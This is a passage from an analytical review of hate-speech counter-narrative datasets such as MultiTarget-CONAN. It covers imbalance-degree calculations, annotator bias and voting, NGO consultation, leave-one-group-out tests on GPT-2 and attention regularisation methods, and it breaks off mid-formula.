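The usual measure of imbalance, the imbalance ratio, is the size of the largest group divided by the size of the smallest, so it doesn't reflect the sizes of the groups in between. If the largest of three groups has 100 examples and the smallest has 5, the ratio is 20 whether the third has 6 examples or 99. *Measuring the Class-imbalance Extent of Multi-class Problems* (Ortigosa-Hernández, Inza and Lozano, 2017) introduced the imbalance degree for this reason.

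The formula for the imbalance degree is:

ID = d(p, e) / d(q, e) + (m − 1)

Here p lists the groups' actual shares, e lists equal shares, and d measures the distance between two lists. The number m counts the groups with less than an equal share. The list q is the most unequal division possible with the same m, in which m groups have no examples, one group has all the surplus, and any others have exactly an equal share. The fraction is therefore never more than 1, and m − 1 adds a whole number to it. By convention, a perfectly balanced dataset scores 0.

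MultiTarget-CONAN's final counts include 4,737 pairs for the seven named groups, excluding the 266 under "other", so an equal share would be about 676.7 pairs per group.

| Group | Pairs | Difference from an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 1,335 | +658.3 |
| Migrants | 957 | +280.3 |
| Women | 662 | −14.7 |
| LGBT+ people | 617 | −59.7 |
| Jews | 594 | −82.7 |
| People of colour | 352 | −324.7 |
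| Disabled people | 220 | −456.7 |

Five groups are below an equal share, so m is 5. One common distance measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. It equals the proportion of pairs that would have to change groups to make the shares equal. Here that is 938.6 of 4,737 pairs, or 0.198. In the most unequal division with five groups below an equal share, those five have no pairs, and the distance is 5/7, or 0.714. Dividing 0.198 by 0.714 gives 0.277, and adding 4 gives an imbalance degree of about 4.28.

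The 4 in that result depends on women being only about 15 pairs short of an equal share. They count as a whole minority class, just as disabled people do with a third of an equal share. Another 18 pairs about women would lower m to 4 and the imbalance degree to 3.34, although the dataset would hardly have changed. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measuring data quality in medical AI, gives the same formula and the same all-or-nothing rule.

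The number can be misleading. DIALOCONAN's groups are similar in size, ranging from 462 dialogues for women to 591 for LGBT+ people. But it scores 3.05, well above the 2.2 for MultiTarget-CONAN's seed, because four of its six groups are slightly below an equal share. By contrast, a dataset with 100 pairs on each of six groups and none on a seventh would score only 1. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018) criticise the measure in *LRID* for assuming that more minority classes always mean more imbalance, and they propose an alternative based on a statistical test.

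The evidence for the measure is also limited. Ortigosa-Hernández and colleagues compared it with how well five kinds of classifier performed on 15 datasets, and found that it tracked poor performance better than the imbalance ratio did. But they subtracted m − 1 before calculating the correlations, so the test supports only the measure's fractional part. They also tested programs that sort examples into classes, not models that write text.

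The two parts of MultiTarget-CONAN's score are best read separately. The whole number shows that three groups were below an equal share in the seed, four in versions 2 to 4, and five in version 5. The fraction rose from about 0.2 in the seed to 0.485 in version 5. Both parts indicate growing imbalance, as does the share of pairs about Muslims, so the trend isn't just a product of the formula.

The calculated 4.28 and the published 4.485 are not strictly comparable, because the published figures cover only the new pairs in each version, while 4.28 covers the whole dataset. Fanton and colleagues also don't name the distance they used. *py imbalance degree*, a free program for the calculation, offers six distances and defaults to the Euclidean one. Under either Euclidean or total variation distance, a version with over half its pairs on Muslims and five groups below an equal share would score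 more than 4.5, so Fanton and colleagues probably used a different one. The choice makes little difference for the final counts, which score 4.25 with the Euclidean distance and 4.26 with the Hellinger distance, another common choice.

The imbalance ratio is cruder but easier to interpret. MultiTarget-CONAN has about six times as many pairs about Muslims as about disabled people. This imbalance affects testing as well as training. In an overall score across all 5,003 pairs, like the one in *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*, the pairs about Muslims count about six times as much as those about disabled people, so a system could do badly on hate against disabled people and still score well.

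### Repairing the balance with target labels

After version 5, Fanton and colleagues tried four ways of steering the model towards a more even mix. Each started from the 3,000 pairs collected so far and added about 500. They also showed reviewers only the first five pairs in each batch of output, to spread the accepted pairs more evenly. The four set-ups differed in their training and prompts:

- Messages from another corpus (imbalance degree 2.14): the researchers prompted the model with hateful statements from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of social media posts with their implied stereotypes written out. They took the same number for each group.
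- Training on arguments (2.10): the model first learned from 128,178 pairs of opposing claims on Kialo, a debating website, and then from the 3,000 pairs. The prompts were hateful messages already in the dataset.
- Labels alone (3.10): the researchers added the name of the group to the marker before each hateful message in the training data. They then prompted the model with a labelled marker and no message.
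- A mixture (2.06): the model learned from the Kialo arguments and the labelled pairs, and the prompts used messages from the other corpus.

All four set-ups produced a more balanced set of new pairs than version 5 had. The labels-only set-up scored about a point higher than the rest, mostly because it left four groups below an equal share instead of three. The fractional part of its score was as low as that of the argument set-up. Labels alone may therefore have worked nearly as well as the other methods, but the results don't show that labels restored the balance, because two of the more successful set-ups used no explicit labels and steered the model with actual hateful messages.

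The repair took more work. Reviewers accepted only 3.3% to 6.4% of the new proposals without changes, compared with 10.9% for version 5, and the new pairs they kept needed more editing on average. But the new pairs were less repetitive, with a repetition rate between 5.5 and 6.0, compared with 8.0 for version 5. Some of the apparent efficiency of the earlier rounds had come from repeatedly accepting the same kind of pair.

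The final dataset is still unbalanced because the repair added 2,000 pairs without removing any of the existing 3,000. Pairs about Muslims make up 26.7% of the 5,003 total, far below their share in version 5 but still more than for any other group. Cutting each of the seven named groups to 220 pairs would make them equal in size, but would discard about two thirds of the pairs.

None of this could restore Roma and overweight people, who were among the nine groups in the seed but no longer had labels of their own that the researchers could ask for. Fanton and colleagues aimed for balance among seven groups and calculated the imbalance degree over the same seven, so the score could improve even if Roma and overweight people disappeared entirely. A few prompts may have mentioned them, since the researchers' list of terms from the Social Bias Inference Corpus includes some for both groups, though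 it treats them as "other targets".

In the finished dataset, 266 pairs (5.3%) are labelled "other". Even if all of them were about Roma or overweight people, the two groups would average 133 pairs each, fewer than any named group has. Users can't select the pairs about Roma by label, so they have to read the whole category to find them.

Labels for Roma and overweight people would have been technically possible, because during the project GPT-2 wrote pairs about groups it had not seen in training. It even wrote one about "muggleborns", a persecuted group in the Harry Potter books, although the reply made no sense. With so few examples to learn from, however, the model might have repeated a handful of arguments. New seed pairs from people who work with these groups would have been a better start.

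### Newer datasets with model-written replies

PANDA and ParsCN used much stronger models than GPT-2, which was used for MultiTarget-CONAN, but the main difference is that their models wrote only the replies. GPT-2 also generated the hateful messages in MultiTarget-CONAN, so it could shift the dataset towards one group. PANDA and ParsCN take their hateful messages from existing collections, which prevents the same feedback loop. Their mix of groups depends on those collections and on how the researchers select from them.

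For PANDA, that selection is hard to check. Bennie and colleagues started with 26,420 Chinese messages that three earlier collections had labelled as hateful or offensive. They included one of the three, a collection about sexism, to increase the amount of sexist hate speech. A Llama model then scored each message for hatefulness from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the 2,974 messages that scored at least 51 and had at least 53 characters.

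A minimum length could favour some groups over others. If people attack one group mainly with short insults and another with long conspiracy theories, the filter removes more of the messages attacking the first group. Bennie and colleagues publish no counts by group before or after filtering, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

The source collections were also poorly labelled. Annotators reviewed 785 of the messages and judged only 41.3% to be hate speech. Another 31.0% were counterspeech, and 27.7% were neither. The reviewed part of PANDA therefore has about 324 confirmed hateful messages, too few to cover many groups well. A model trained on the whole set could learn to argue against people defending a group.

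ParsCN's first 600 pairs include 100 for each of six categories. But a category can contain several groups, which may not be equally represented. "Nationality", for example, covers Afghans, Chinese people and Arabs, among others. Some of the categories also aren't comparable with those in the English datasets. "Politics" includes attacks on the government, and "occupation" includes complaints about the police, which many people would not call hate speech.

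For the model-written replies, Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity had a program find similar pairs from the first stage and add them to the prompt as examples. A message about a group with few pairs may therefore get examples about a different group, as can happen with Schmidt and Koch's browser extension. The number of pairs per group doesn't show whether this makes the replies worse, and neither do ParsCN's published averages for relevance and tone, which aren't broken down by group.

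DIALOCONAN is closer to the original loop, because models also wrote the hateful turns in some of its dialogues. The researchers started each of these dialogues with a hateful message from an existing one, which fixed the target group in advance. Even so, they told reviewers to reword any turn that clearly attacked a different group, so that it matched the label. The groups have near-equal counts in the finished dataset partly because people planned the targets and corrected mismatches. If a team let newer models invent hateful messages without these steps, one group could still dominate.

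## How annotators' choices shape the replies

As with DIALOCONAN, people's choices shape every dataset of counter-narratives. Annotators decide which messages count as hate, which group each one attacks, what a good reply looks like and which replies score well. Any of these choices can harm one group more than another. For example, if annotators don't recognise a coded insult, nobody writes a reply to it. Researchers have measured such effects mostly in hate speech labels and much less in replies.

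### Which messages count as hate

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that annotators' ratings of toxicity (how rude or hurtful a text is) correlated with signs of African American English in several widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. Annotators who were told that a tweet was in the dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

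Annotators' beliefs, as well as their knowledge, affect how they rate posts. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, five of which expressed prejudice against Black people without slurs or swearing. The higher a person scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found those five posts (a correlation of −0.57). More conservative people also found them less racist, but the correlation was weaker (−0.44). The rater's own race mattered less. Black participants gave the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants 3.59, and the two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly. In a second study with 571 posts and 173 raters, people with more racist beliefs again tended to give lower ratings.

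Conservative raters were also more likely to find harmless posts in African American English offensive. If such raters labelled a dataset, its "hateful" messages would include too few attacks on Black people and too many ordinary remarks by them. A model trained to answer those messages could then learn to argue with Black speakers. This is an inference, but many defences of a group were similarly mislabelled as hate in PANDA's source collections.

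Newer work shows that outsiders make different mistakes about different groups. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected six ratings from US residents for each of 6,822 machine-written posts, three from members of the group the post was about and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed about whether a post was toxic in 27.5% of cases. For posts about women, Jews, Black people and LGBTQ+ people, outsiders more often saw harm where members of the group saw none. For posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. The two kinds of error were about equally common for posts about Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims.

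When annotators miss an attack on a group, no counter-narrative is written in reply. They can also mistake harmless speech for an attack, and a model may then learn to lecture people about a joke or a slur they have reclaimed.

Researchers disagree about how much annotators' identity matters. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined posts that split annotators into opposing camps and found that ethnicity and gender were consistent sources of the split. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, found generally small differences between groups of annotators. The association between political ideology and hate speech labels was 0.17 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Annotators further to the right used the label slightly more often, whereas conservatives in the 2021 study were less likely to see racism in anti-Black posts. The two studies may differ on this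 because posts about elections attack many kinds of people. The small average effect is also compatible with the splits found in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, since identity could matter little for most posts and a great deal for a few contested ones.

### What a majority vote hides

When annotators disagree, most dataset builders settle on a single label. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counted 48 that use a simple majority and nine that discard disputed messages. More than half of the datasets (78) report nothing about who the annotators were, so users can't tell whose judgments the labels reflect.

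An invented example shows how a vote can go wrong. A panel of five judges a message containing a coded insult. One member knows the code and always recognises it. The other four each recognise it 30% of the time, independently of one another. The panel labels the message hateful if at least two of the four join the member who knows:

P = 1 − 0.7⁴ − 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.35

So the panel misses the insult about 65% of the time, although one member is right every time. The result depends heavily on who else is on the panel:

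| Members who always recognise the insult | Chance of a "hateful" label |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 16% |
| 1 of 5 | 35% |
| 2 of 5 | 66% |
| 3 of 5 | 100% |

Discarding disputed messages is worse. If one panel member knows the code, the vote is unanimous only when the other four also spot the insult, which happens 0.8% of the time. The dataset would lose the other 99.2% of these messages. Counting a message as hateful if even one member flags it would catch every such insult. But if each member wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, this rule would mislabel 23% of them, compared with 0.1% under a majority vote.

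The numbers are only an illustration, and real annotators aren't independent. People with similar backgrounds tend to miss the same things. If the four always missed or caught the insult together, the panel would label it hateful 30% of the time.

Annotators in real projects split in the same way. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, cite interviews from a project on gang-related tweets, in which annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and chose different labels than graduate students did. On an ordinary crowdwork platform, such annotators would be rare and outvoted. Davani and colleagues also point out that voting can make a dataset inconsistent, because one panel may find a phrase hateful and another may find it harmless.

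*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, goes further and calls majority voting a source of discrimination that typically favours a Western, White, male perspective. The ModelCitizens results complicate this, because members of a group can also be outvoted when they consider a post harmless. A majority of outsiders can therefore apply too many hate labels as well as too few.

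### One group label for each message

MultiTarget-CONAN's reviewers gave each accepted pair one label for the group attacked. That works poorly for a message about Black women, which belongs under both "women" and "people of colour". Some labels also cover several groups. The pair about transgender people that an editor corrected is labelled LGBT+, so an audit that relied on the labels couldn't show whether replies about transgender people are worse than those about gay men.

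Some messages don't identify their target. One post in ModelCitizens says the best approach is to keep "them" from coming here. Its label is "Asian", but "them" could equally refer to migrants from anywhere. Another post tells women not to wear a hijab, and its label is "Muslim". The study defined members of the target group by that label, so a Muslim man would have counted as a member and a non-Muslim woman as an outsider, even though the post addresses women.

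Someone replying to a post labelled only "Muslim" may defend freedom of religion and ignore the post's sexism. A system that picks examples or facts by label may pick the wrong ones if the label is wrong or partial. These effects are plausible, but the evidence about labels comes from detection datasets and doesn't show how often such labels spoil a counter-narrative.

### What a good reply looks like

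A small number of people determined what counted as a good reply in MultiTarget-CONAN: the 20 experts at two NGOs who supplied the seed pairs, and the three student interns who served as reviewers. The interns worked on the project for 18 weeks, and Fanton and colleagues trained them for two weeks. In training, they read NGO guidelines, all 880 seed pairs and 100 examples of expert editing, then practised editing and discussed their edits with an NGO operator.

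This training probably made the interns more consistent, but it also taught them to judge new replies by the habits of two organisations. They were told to approve valid pairs, edit those that needed small changes, and discard those whose reply was irrelevant or broke the guidelines. They also had to check any facts. These rules gave them no reason to reject a valid but clichéd reply, which helps to explain how replies that the interns themselves found stereotyped entered the dataset unedited. Such pairs rose from 1.5% of the model's proposals in version 2 to 10.9% in version 5.

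The interns were also asked to make minimal edits, so they had little room to add their own knowledge. In every round, GPT-2 contributed more new words than they did.

Bonaldi and colleagues note that guidelines for activists usually recommend a polite, empathetic and constructive tone. This still leaves room for sharp replies. In *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation* (Zheng, Ross and Magdy, 2026), five students labelled the strategies in 2,728 replies from MultiTarget-CONAN. About 54% of the replies used facts, 25% showed empathy, 20% denounced the message and 14% pointed out hypocrisy. The students judged only 10% of the replies positive towards the hateful speaker and 37% antagonistic, though an antagonistic reply can still be free of insults.

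Other projects have taught nearly the opposite style. The guidelines for *CrowdCounter* (2024) offered writers six strategies, including humour, questions and shaming, but excluded factual replies as a type because experts don't recommend them. A model fine-tuned on CrowdCounter might question or shame someone who posts a false crime statistic, while one fine-tuned on MultiTarget-CONAN would be more likely to correct the number.

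A house style can therefore favour some groups without anyone intending it. Replies based on facts suit groups that mostly face false claims, if the writer knows the facts, but are less useful to groups that mostly face threats or contempt, which contain no claim to correct. Bonaldi and colleagues report that non-experts more often resort to simple strategies such as denouncing the message, which could answer any attack on any group.

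Who writes the reply may matter too. *Perceiving and Countering Hate* (2024) analysed 1,261 hateful posts and participants' replies to them. On every topic, people found a post more hateful if it attacked a group they belonged to. Participants who shared the target's identity were more satisfied with their replies to hate about race and disability, and thought their replies were more effective when the hate was about race or religion. But participants, especially women, found replies to hate against women harder to write and expected them to be less effective.

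These are writers' opinions of their own work, so the replies may have been better or worse than they thought. Still, the results suggest that asking members of a group to write replies may not work equally well for every group. Women asked to answer misogyny may need more support than people doing the same task on other topics.

### Which replies score well

Raters' preferences can become the standard of quality for a dataset or benchmark. In 26 of the 74 counter-narrative studies that Dinkar and colleagues surveyed, the researchers themselves or other academics labelled or rated replies. Some papers use "expert" to mean an NGO worker, while others use it for someone trained in computer science or linguistics. The difference matters because researchers also use expert scores to check LLM judges.

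Even people with similar backgrounds disagree about which strategies a reply uses. The five annotators in the study by Zheng and colleagues were all computer science students aged 21 to 30. Their agreement was 0.44 on whether a reply used facts and 0.28 on whether it pointed out hypocrisy (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Zheng and colleagues then trained separate classifiers on each student's labels and used them to rank 15 language models by how well they followed instructions about strategy. The rankings from classifiers that had passed a check against expert rankings mostly agreed, except for hypocrisy.

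Differences between individual raters may therefore matter little when choosing the best model overall. But the test covered five similar people, who identified strategies rather than judging quality. It can't show whether Jewish and non-Jewish raters would prefer the same reply to an antisemitic message, or whether the ranking of models would differ between target groups.

The best-known evidence that groups prefer different replies is weak. In *Thou Shalt Not Hate*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2018) collected comments opposing hateful YouTube videos about Jews, Black people and LGBT people. For each group and each type of comment, they picked ten comments with at least two replies each and had annotators judge whether the replies agreed with the comment. In the table below, "affiliation" means claiming a bond with the hateful speaker or the group attacked.

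| Type of comment | Videos about Jews | Videos about LGBT people | Videos about Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 29% of 112 replies agreed | 47% of 49 | 36% of 22 |
| Hypocrisy | 43% of 114 | 41% of 68 | 39% of 33 |
| Warning of consequences | 71% of 45 | 27% of 30 | 35% of 55 |
| Affiliation | 51% of 121 | 41% of 76 | 1% of 86 |
| Denouncing | 44% of 124 | 44% of 85 | 19% of 120 |
| Humour | 47% of 62 | 65% of 101 | 29% of 49 |
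| Positive tone | 42% of 156 | 39% of 54 | 6% of 165 |
| Hostile language | 36% of 87 | 43% of 105 | 48% of 66 |

Mathew and colleagues take these figures, along with the number of likes, as evidence of what the attacked communities prefer, but nobody checked who wrote the replies. Many people who watch a hateful video agree with it, so a low figure may mean only that a comment annoyed them. With ten comments in each cell, one long quarrel could also change a percentage a lot.

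The paper also says that the communities under attack don't welcome hostile comments, and Bonaldi and colleagues repeat this in their survey, but the table doesn't support it. On videos about Black people, hostile comments won more agreement than any other type, while comments with a positive tone won almost none. There are other arguments for politeness, such as the risk that hostility escalates a quarrel or discourages others from joining in.

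Some researchers now cite the YouTube results as a reason to tailor replies to the target group. Building a tool that uses humour to defend LGBT+ people and warnings to defend Jews would mean assuming, from a few dozen comments by strangers, that everyone in each group prefers the same kind of reply. Asking people from those groups what they prefer would be a better start.

### What NGOs ask for

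Researchers seldom consult the people with a stake in the work. Dinkar and colleagues classed six of the 74 studies as consulting them and another four as consulting or possibly including them, which is at most about one study in seven. Lack of money and contacts is part of the reason. For example, one team used crowdworkers because it had no direct access to NGO operators.

Reusing old datasets also lets researchers avoid new consultation. Nearly half of the studies took hateful messages or replies from an existing dataset, and two thirds of those used one from the CONAN family. The NGO operators who helped build these datasets a few years ago therefore still influence much of the field, but researchers don't have to ask them whether their advice has changed.

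The five NGOs in the focus groups wanted to know things about a hateful post that its text doesn't reveal:

- They asked how old the post was, because answering an old one can bring it new attention.
- They wanted to see how often people had viewed and shared it, to judge whether a reply was worth the risk to their own safety.
- They wanted to know whether it was part of a pile-on, which may require many quick replies rather than one careful one.

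They also wanted replies that address more than one reader. A single reply might shut down the attacker, give the person attacked a source of help and explain the problem to bystanders. Some NGOs have strict policies against engaging with attackers. An annotator who sees only a message and a reply can't judge most of this, so a reply could get the top score for suitableness even if an NGO would never post it.

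The NGOs disagreed about other matters. The young activists at one NGO, who were survivors of gender-based violence, all agreed that machine-written replies should be labelled as such. They also opposed giving a bot a female persona, because people might dismiss what it wrote. But some wanted a male persona, which they thought attackers would take more seriously, while others wanted the bot to be as neutral as possible. All five NGOs work on violence against women, so organisations that defend migrants or disabled people may have other priorities.

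### Keeping disagreement and recruiting from target groups

One remedy is to keep every annotator's label instead of only the majority label. Davani and colleagues trained a model with a shared part that processes the message and a separate output for each annotator. On seven labelling tasks, including hate speech detection, it did as well as or better than a model trained on majority labels. The spread of its outputs also tracked real disagreement between annotators better than standard measures of uncertainty. A tool for NGO operators could use this spread to flag messages that need a second opinion.

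Keeping every annotator's labels can't preserve the views of people who didn't annotate. The hate speech dataset that Davani and colleagues used has 27,665 posts and only 18 annotators, with about three labels per post. If none of the 18 knows a coded insult against Roma, their labels won't reveal it, even if all of them are kept.

Recruiting members of the target group addresses this more directly. Suvarna and colleagues trained detection models on ratings from members of each group, and the smaller model beat OpenAI's o4-mini by 5.5% on unseen posts. The test also used group members' ratings as the right answers, which gave the trained model an advantage. The result shows that a model can learn those judgements, but not that counter-narratives would improve.

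Annotators from small groups are hard to recruit. ModelCitizens took its posts from a collection covering 13 groups but kept only eight of the groups, partly because those were well represented among workers on Prolific, the recruitment platform. Neither disabled people nor Roma were included. The groups with the fewest pairs in counter-narrative datasets may therefore also be the ones whose members are hardest to recruit as annotators, at least through crowdwork. NGOs could help to reach them, but this takes money and time.

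Belonging to a group doesn't guarantee a particular judgement either. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. They recruited half of them for their direct experience of the topic, such as having migrated. That experience made no significant difference to how harmful people found the posts, even though the researchers had chosen posts on which it should matter. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect. The groups also overlapped, since seven of the 52 people recruited as lacking such experience reported having it.

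Asking people to recall their experience changed how they rated the posts. Before rating anything, 60 participants read a short story about a related conflict and discussed it with a chatbot, which turned their answers into a first-person account. They then gave the posts an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for those who had skipped this stage, and agreed with one another less. Munir and colleagues take the lower agreement as evidence that people drew on their own lives rather than guessing what the researchers wanted. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some participants may have been more eager to please than others.

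*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotator disagreement, warns against predicting a person's labels from their group. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of communities' attitudes to reclaimed slurs, argues that even comparing a community's members with outsiders hides the differences among members. One gay man may hear a slur as affectionate and another may hear it as an insult. Recruiting only one annotator from each group would therefore replace the majority's view with one person's.

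Bonaldi and colleagues warn that long exposure to abuse can harm annotators' mental health. Fanton and colleagues limited their interns to two or three hours a day, told them to take regular breaks and met them every week to look for signs of distress. Members of the target group may need more protection, since people find hate against their own group more hateful. A project could reduce their exposure by asking them to judge only messages on which other annotators disagree, but they would then never see an insult that everyone else had missed. Showing them a small random sample of the other messages as well would catch some of these insults.

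Annotators can discuss their disagreements instead of voting. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) reports that working with annotators to find out why they disagreed helped them understand one another's readings. A discussion gives the one person who knows a coded insult a chance to explain it, which a vote doesn't. It also takes longer, and a confident speaker may sway the rest.

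Annotators don't always have to agree on one reply to a message. A dataset can keep several and record who preferred which. Schmidt and Koch's browser extension shows three suggestions at a time. A similar tool could include replies that different members of the target group preferred and let the user choose which one to post.

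## How fine-tuned models handle groups they were not trained on

Even a carefully annotated dataset leaves some groups out, so a fine-tuned model will sometimes answer hate speech against a group missing from its training data. Researchers simulate this with a leave-one-target-out test. They train a model without examples about one target group, then test it on hate speech against that group. In two such tests on GPT-2, replies about the missing group overlapped less with the reference replies and engaged less with the claims in the hate speech. Both tests are several years old, and it is unclear whether current chat models have the same weakness.

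### Leaving out one group at a time

In their 2022 test, Tekiroğlu and colleagues used GPT-2 with top-k sampling because it offered the best balance of new wording, specificity and low repetition among the combinations they had tried. From MultiTarget-CONAN they took 600 pairs about each of five groups: Jews, LGBT+ people, migrants, Muslims and women. Another 729 pairs, about people of colour, disabled people and "other" targets, brought the total to 3,729.

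The researchers then fine-tuned five copies of GPT-2, each on the data for four of the five groups plus the 729 extra pairs, and tested each copy on the 600 messages about the remaining group. Each copy generated five replies per message, and the researchers kept the one that overlapped most with the reference reply.

When the training data covered every group, GPT-2 scored 0.196 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. With the same decoding and selection methods, it scored 10% to 18% lower (0.160 to 0.176) for groups absent from the training data. Longer matches became much rarer, with BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of up to four words, falling from 0.0153 to between 0.0035 and 0.0068. GPT-2 has a higher ROUGE-L score of 0.264 in the paper's main results, but that comes from picking the best of 20 replies instead of the best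 of five, so comparing it with the scores for absent groups would exaggerate the drop.

Even the fairer comparison isn't exact. The model trained on every group had about 4,000 training pairs, while the others had at most 3,129. Its score is also an average over all the groups, and Tekiroğlu and colleagues don't report it for each group. Among the five groups left out of training, scores were lowest for LGBT+ people and highest for women, but the same might have been true with both groups in the training data. Lower overlap is also only indirect evidence of worse replies, since a good reply can use different words from the reference, and nobody rated the replies in this test.

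Other automatic measures did not get worse. The repetition rate was between 4.6 and 5.3, about the same as for the reference replies. Novelty rose slightly, from 0.702 to between 0.712 and 0.729, which Tekiroğlu and colleagues take as a sign that unfamiliar messages led GPT-2 to produce new arguments. The rise could also come from new words in old arguments. If a model trained on replies about mosques writes the same reply about synagogues, "synagogues" counts as a new word even though the argument hasn't changed.

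The researchers never left people of colour or disabled people out of the fine-tuning data, because MultiTarget-CONAN has too few pairs about them for a good test. The results therefore cover only the five groups with the most data. Groups that barely appear in any dataset, such as Roma, could fare worse than these five. GPT-2's pretraining data probably included a lot of text about Jews and Muslims, so the model had still been trained on text about them even when the fine-tuning data left them out.

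### Help from a similar group

Overlap was highest for women and Muslims. Tekiroğlu and colleagues suggest that the model did better on these two groups because its training data still included a group similar to each. To measure similarity, they calculated how novel the reference replies about each absent group were compared with the training replies about each remaining group. Lower novelty means the two sets of replies are more alike.

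| Absent group | ROUGE-L | Closest group in training (novelty) | Second closest (novelty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.176 | LGBT+ people (0.763) | Muslims (0.776) |
| Muslims | 0.174 | Jews (0.761) | Migrants (0.764) |
| Migrants | 0.166 | Muslims (0.769) | Jews (0.780) |
| Jews | 0.161 | Muslims (0.775) | LGBT+ people (0.781) |
| LGBT+ people | 0.160 | Muslims (0.770) | Women (0.771) |

Their explanation is that Muslims and Jews are both religious groups, while hate against women and hate against LGBT+ people both concern gender. Bonaldi (2025), in *Machines Against Rage*, adds that people may attack women and LGBT+ people because both groups seem to violate patriarchal rules. An argument that defends one group could then also work for the other.

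The figures only partly support this. Replies about women are clearly closest to those about LGBT+ people. But replies about Muslims are almost as close to those about migrants as to those about Jews, and replies about LGBT+ people are no closer to those about women than to those about Muslims. The high overlap for Muslims may also have a simpler cause, which Tekiroğlu and colleagues mention. The reference replies about Muslims repeat the same words more than those about any other group, which makes them easier to match.

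Tekiroğlu and colleagues also checked whether overlap depended on the most similar training group. Across the five absent groups, overlap was higher when the reference replies were less novel relative to that group (the average correlation between novelty and overlap was −0.889). The correlation weakened to −0.416 when they measured novelty against the rest of the training data, excluding the closest group. They conclude that high overlap requires a strongly related group in the training data.

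That conclusion is too strong. Each correlation is based on only five points, one per group. A 95% confidence interval around −0.416 therefore runs from roughly −0.95 to 0.74, so the two correlations may not differ. The researchers also removed the closest group from the novelty calculation without retraining the models, so the replies still came from models that had learned from that group. A direct test would train one model without data on Muslims or Jews and another without data on Muslims or women, then compare their replies to hate against Muslims.

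If similar groups do help, dataset builders can't predict how well a model will handle a group from that group's number of pairs alone. A model trained without examples about Roma might apply what it learned from replies about migrants, since people accuse both groups of crime and of living off the state. Disabled people have no obvious counterpart among the other groups in MultiTarget-CONAN, so leaving them out of training might reduce the quality of replies about them more. The dataset's 220 pairs about disabled people aren't enough to test this.

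### Attention to identity words

In *Weigh Your Own Words*, Bonaldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2023) suspect that models write vague replies because fine-tuning makes them concentrate on a few words in the hateful message, especially the name of the group. If "migrant" has much more influence than the rest of the message, the reply will fit any attack on migrants.

One of their examples is a message claiming that migrants become citizens after five years, even without a valid residence permit or with a criminal record, and so destroy the welfare state. An ordinary fine-tuned GPT-2 gave the most attention to the word "migrant" and generated the reply that migrants "are just people trying to make a better life for themselves", which doesn't address citizenship or welfare.

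Attention is the mechanism through which a model combines information from different words. In each layer of GPT-2, the new representation of a word is a weighted sum over that word and all the words before it:

s(i) = Σ a(i, j) × c(j)

Here c(j) is the current representation of word j, and a(i, j) is the weight that word j receives when the model updates word i. The weights for each i add up to 1, so a higher weight for "migrant" leaves less for the other words.

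Bonaldi and colleagues had three annotators mark identity terms, such as "refugee", and prejudice terms, such as "steal", among the 50 most frequent words in the MultiTarget-CONAN pairs about each group. While GPT-2 produced replies, the marked words in the hateful messages received an average attention weight of 0.013, compared with 0.008 for other words. Their weight also varied more from one generation step to the next, which suggests that they mattered at particular points in the reply.

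This supports the theory less than it may seem to. The 0.013 figure combines identity terms with prejudice terms such as "steal", which a specific reply ought to take into account. The other words include "the" and "of", which may get little attention in any text.

Bonaldi and colleagues then tested whether concentrated attention goes with vague replies. They measured concentration with entropy:

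H(i) = −Σ a(i, j) × log a(i, j)

Entropy is high when the attention weights are nearly equal and low when one word gets most of the weight. It is 1.39 for four words at 0.25 each, and 0.17 for one word at 0.97 and three at 0.01. Across the replies raters scored in the 2022 experiments, average entropy correlated with specificity at 0.42, meaning that replies with more evenly spread attention tended to be more specific.

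The correlation alone can't show that concentrated attention makes replies vague, because reply length could account for some or all of it. The highest possible entropy rises with the number of words, from 3.00 for 20 words to 3.69 for 40, so longer replies will tend to have higher entropy. They also have more room for specific arguments. Bonaldi and colleagues averaged the entropy over each reply without adjusting for its length.

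### Two ways to change the attention

A better test is to change the attention and see whether the replies improve. Bonaldi and colleagues did this with regularisation, adding a term to the loss (the quantity that training minimises) so that training discourages certain patterns of attention as well as wrong predictions.

The first method is entropy-based attention regularisation (EAR). Attanasio and colleagues had introduced it in 2022 to stop hate speech detectors from relying too heavily on identity words. Its loss is:

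Loss = E − α × (1 / (|L| × |C|)) × Σ H(i, l)

- E is the ordinary prediction error, which is large when the model gives the correct next words a low probability.
- H(i, l) is the entropy of the attention for word i in layer l. The sum covers every word and every layer.
- |L| is the number of layers and |C| the number of words, so dividing by both turns the sum into an average.
- α sets the strength of the added term. The final experiments used 1.

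Because of the minus sign, higher entropy makes the loss smaller, and training pushes the model towards more even attention.

The second method, Kullback-Leibler attention regularisation (KLAR), sets a fixed share of attention for the marked words. Suppose the context of word i contains a set R of marked words and a set N of other words. The target weight for each word j is:

- t(i, j) = λ / |R| if word j is marked
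- t(i, j) = (1 − λ) / |N| if it is not

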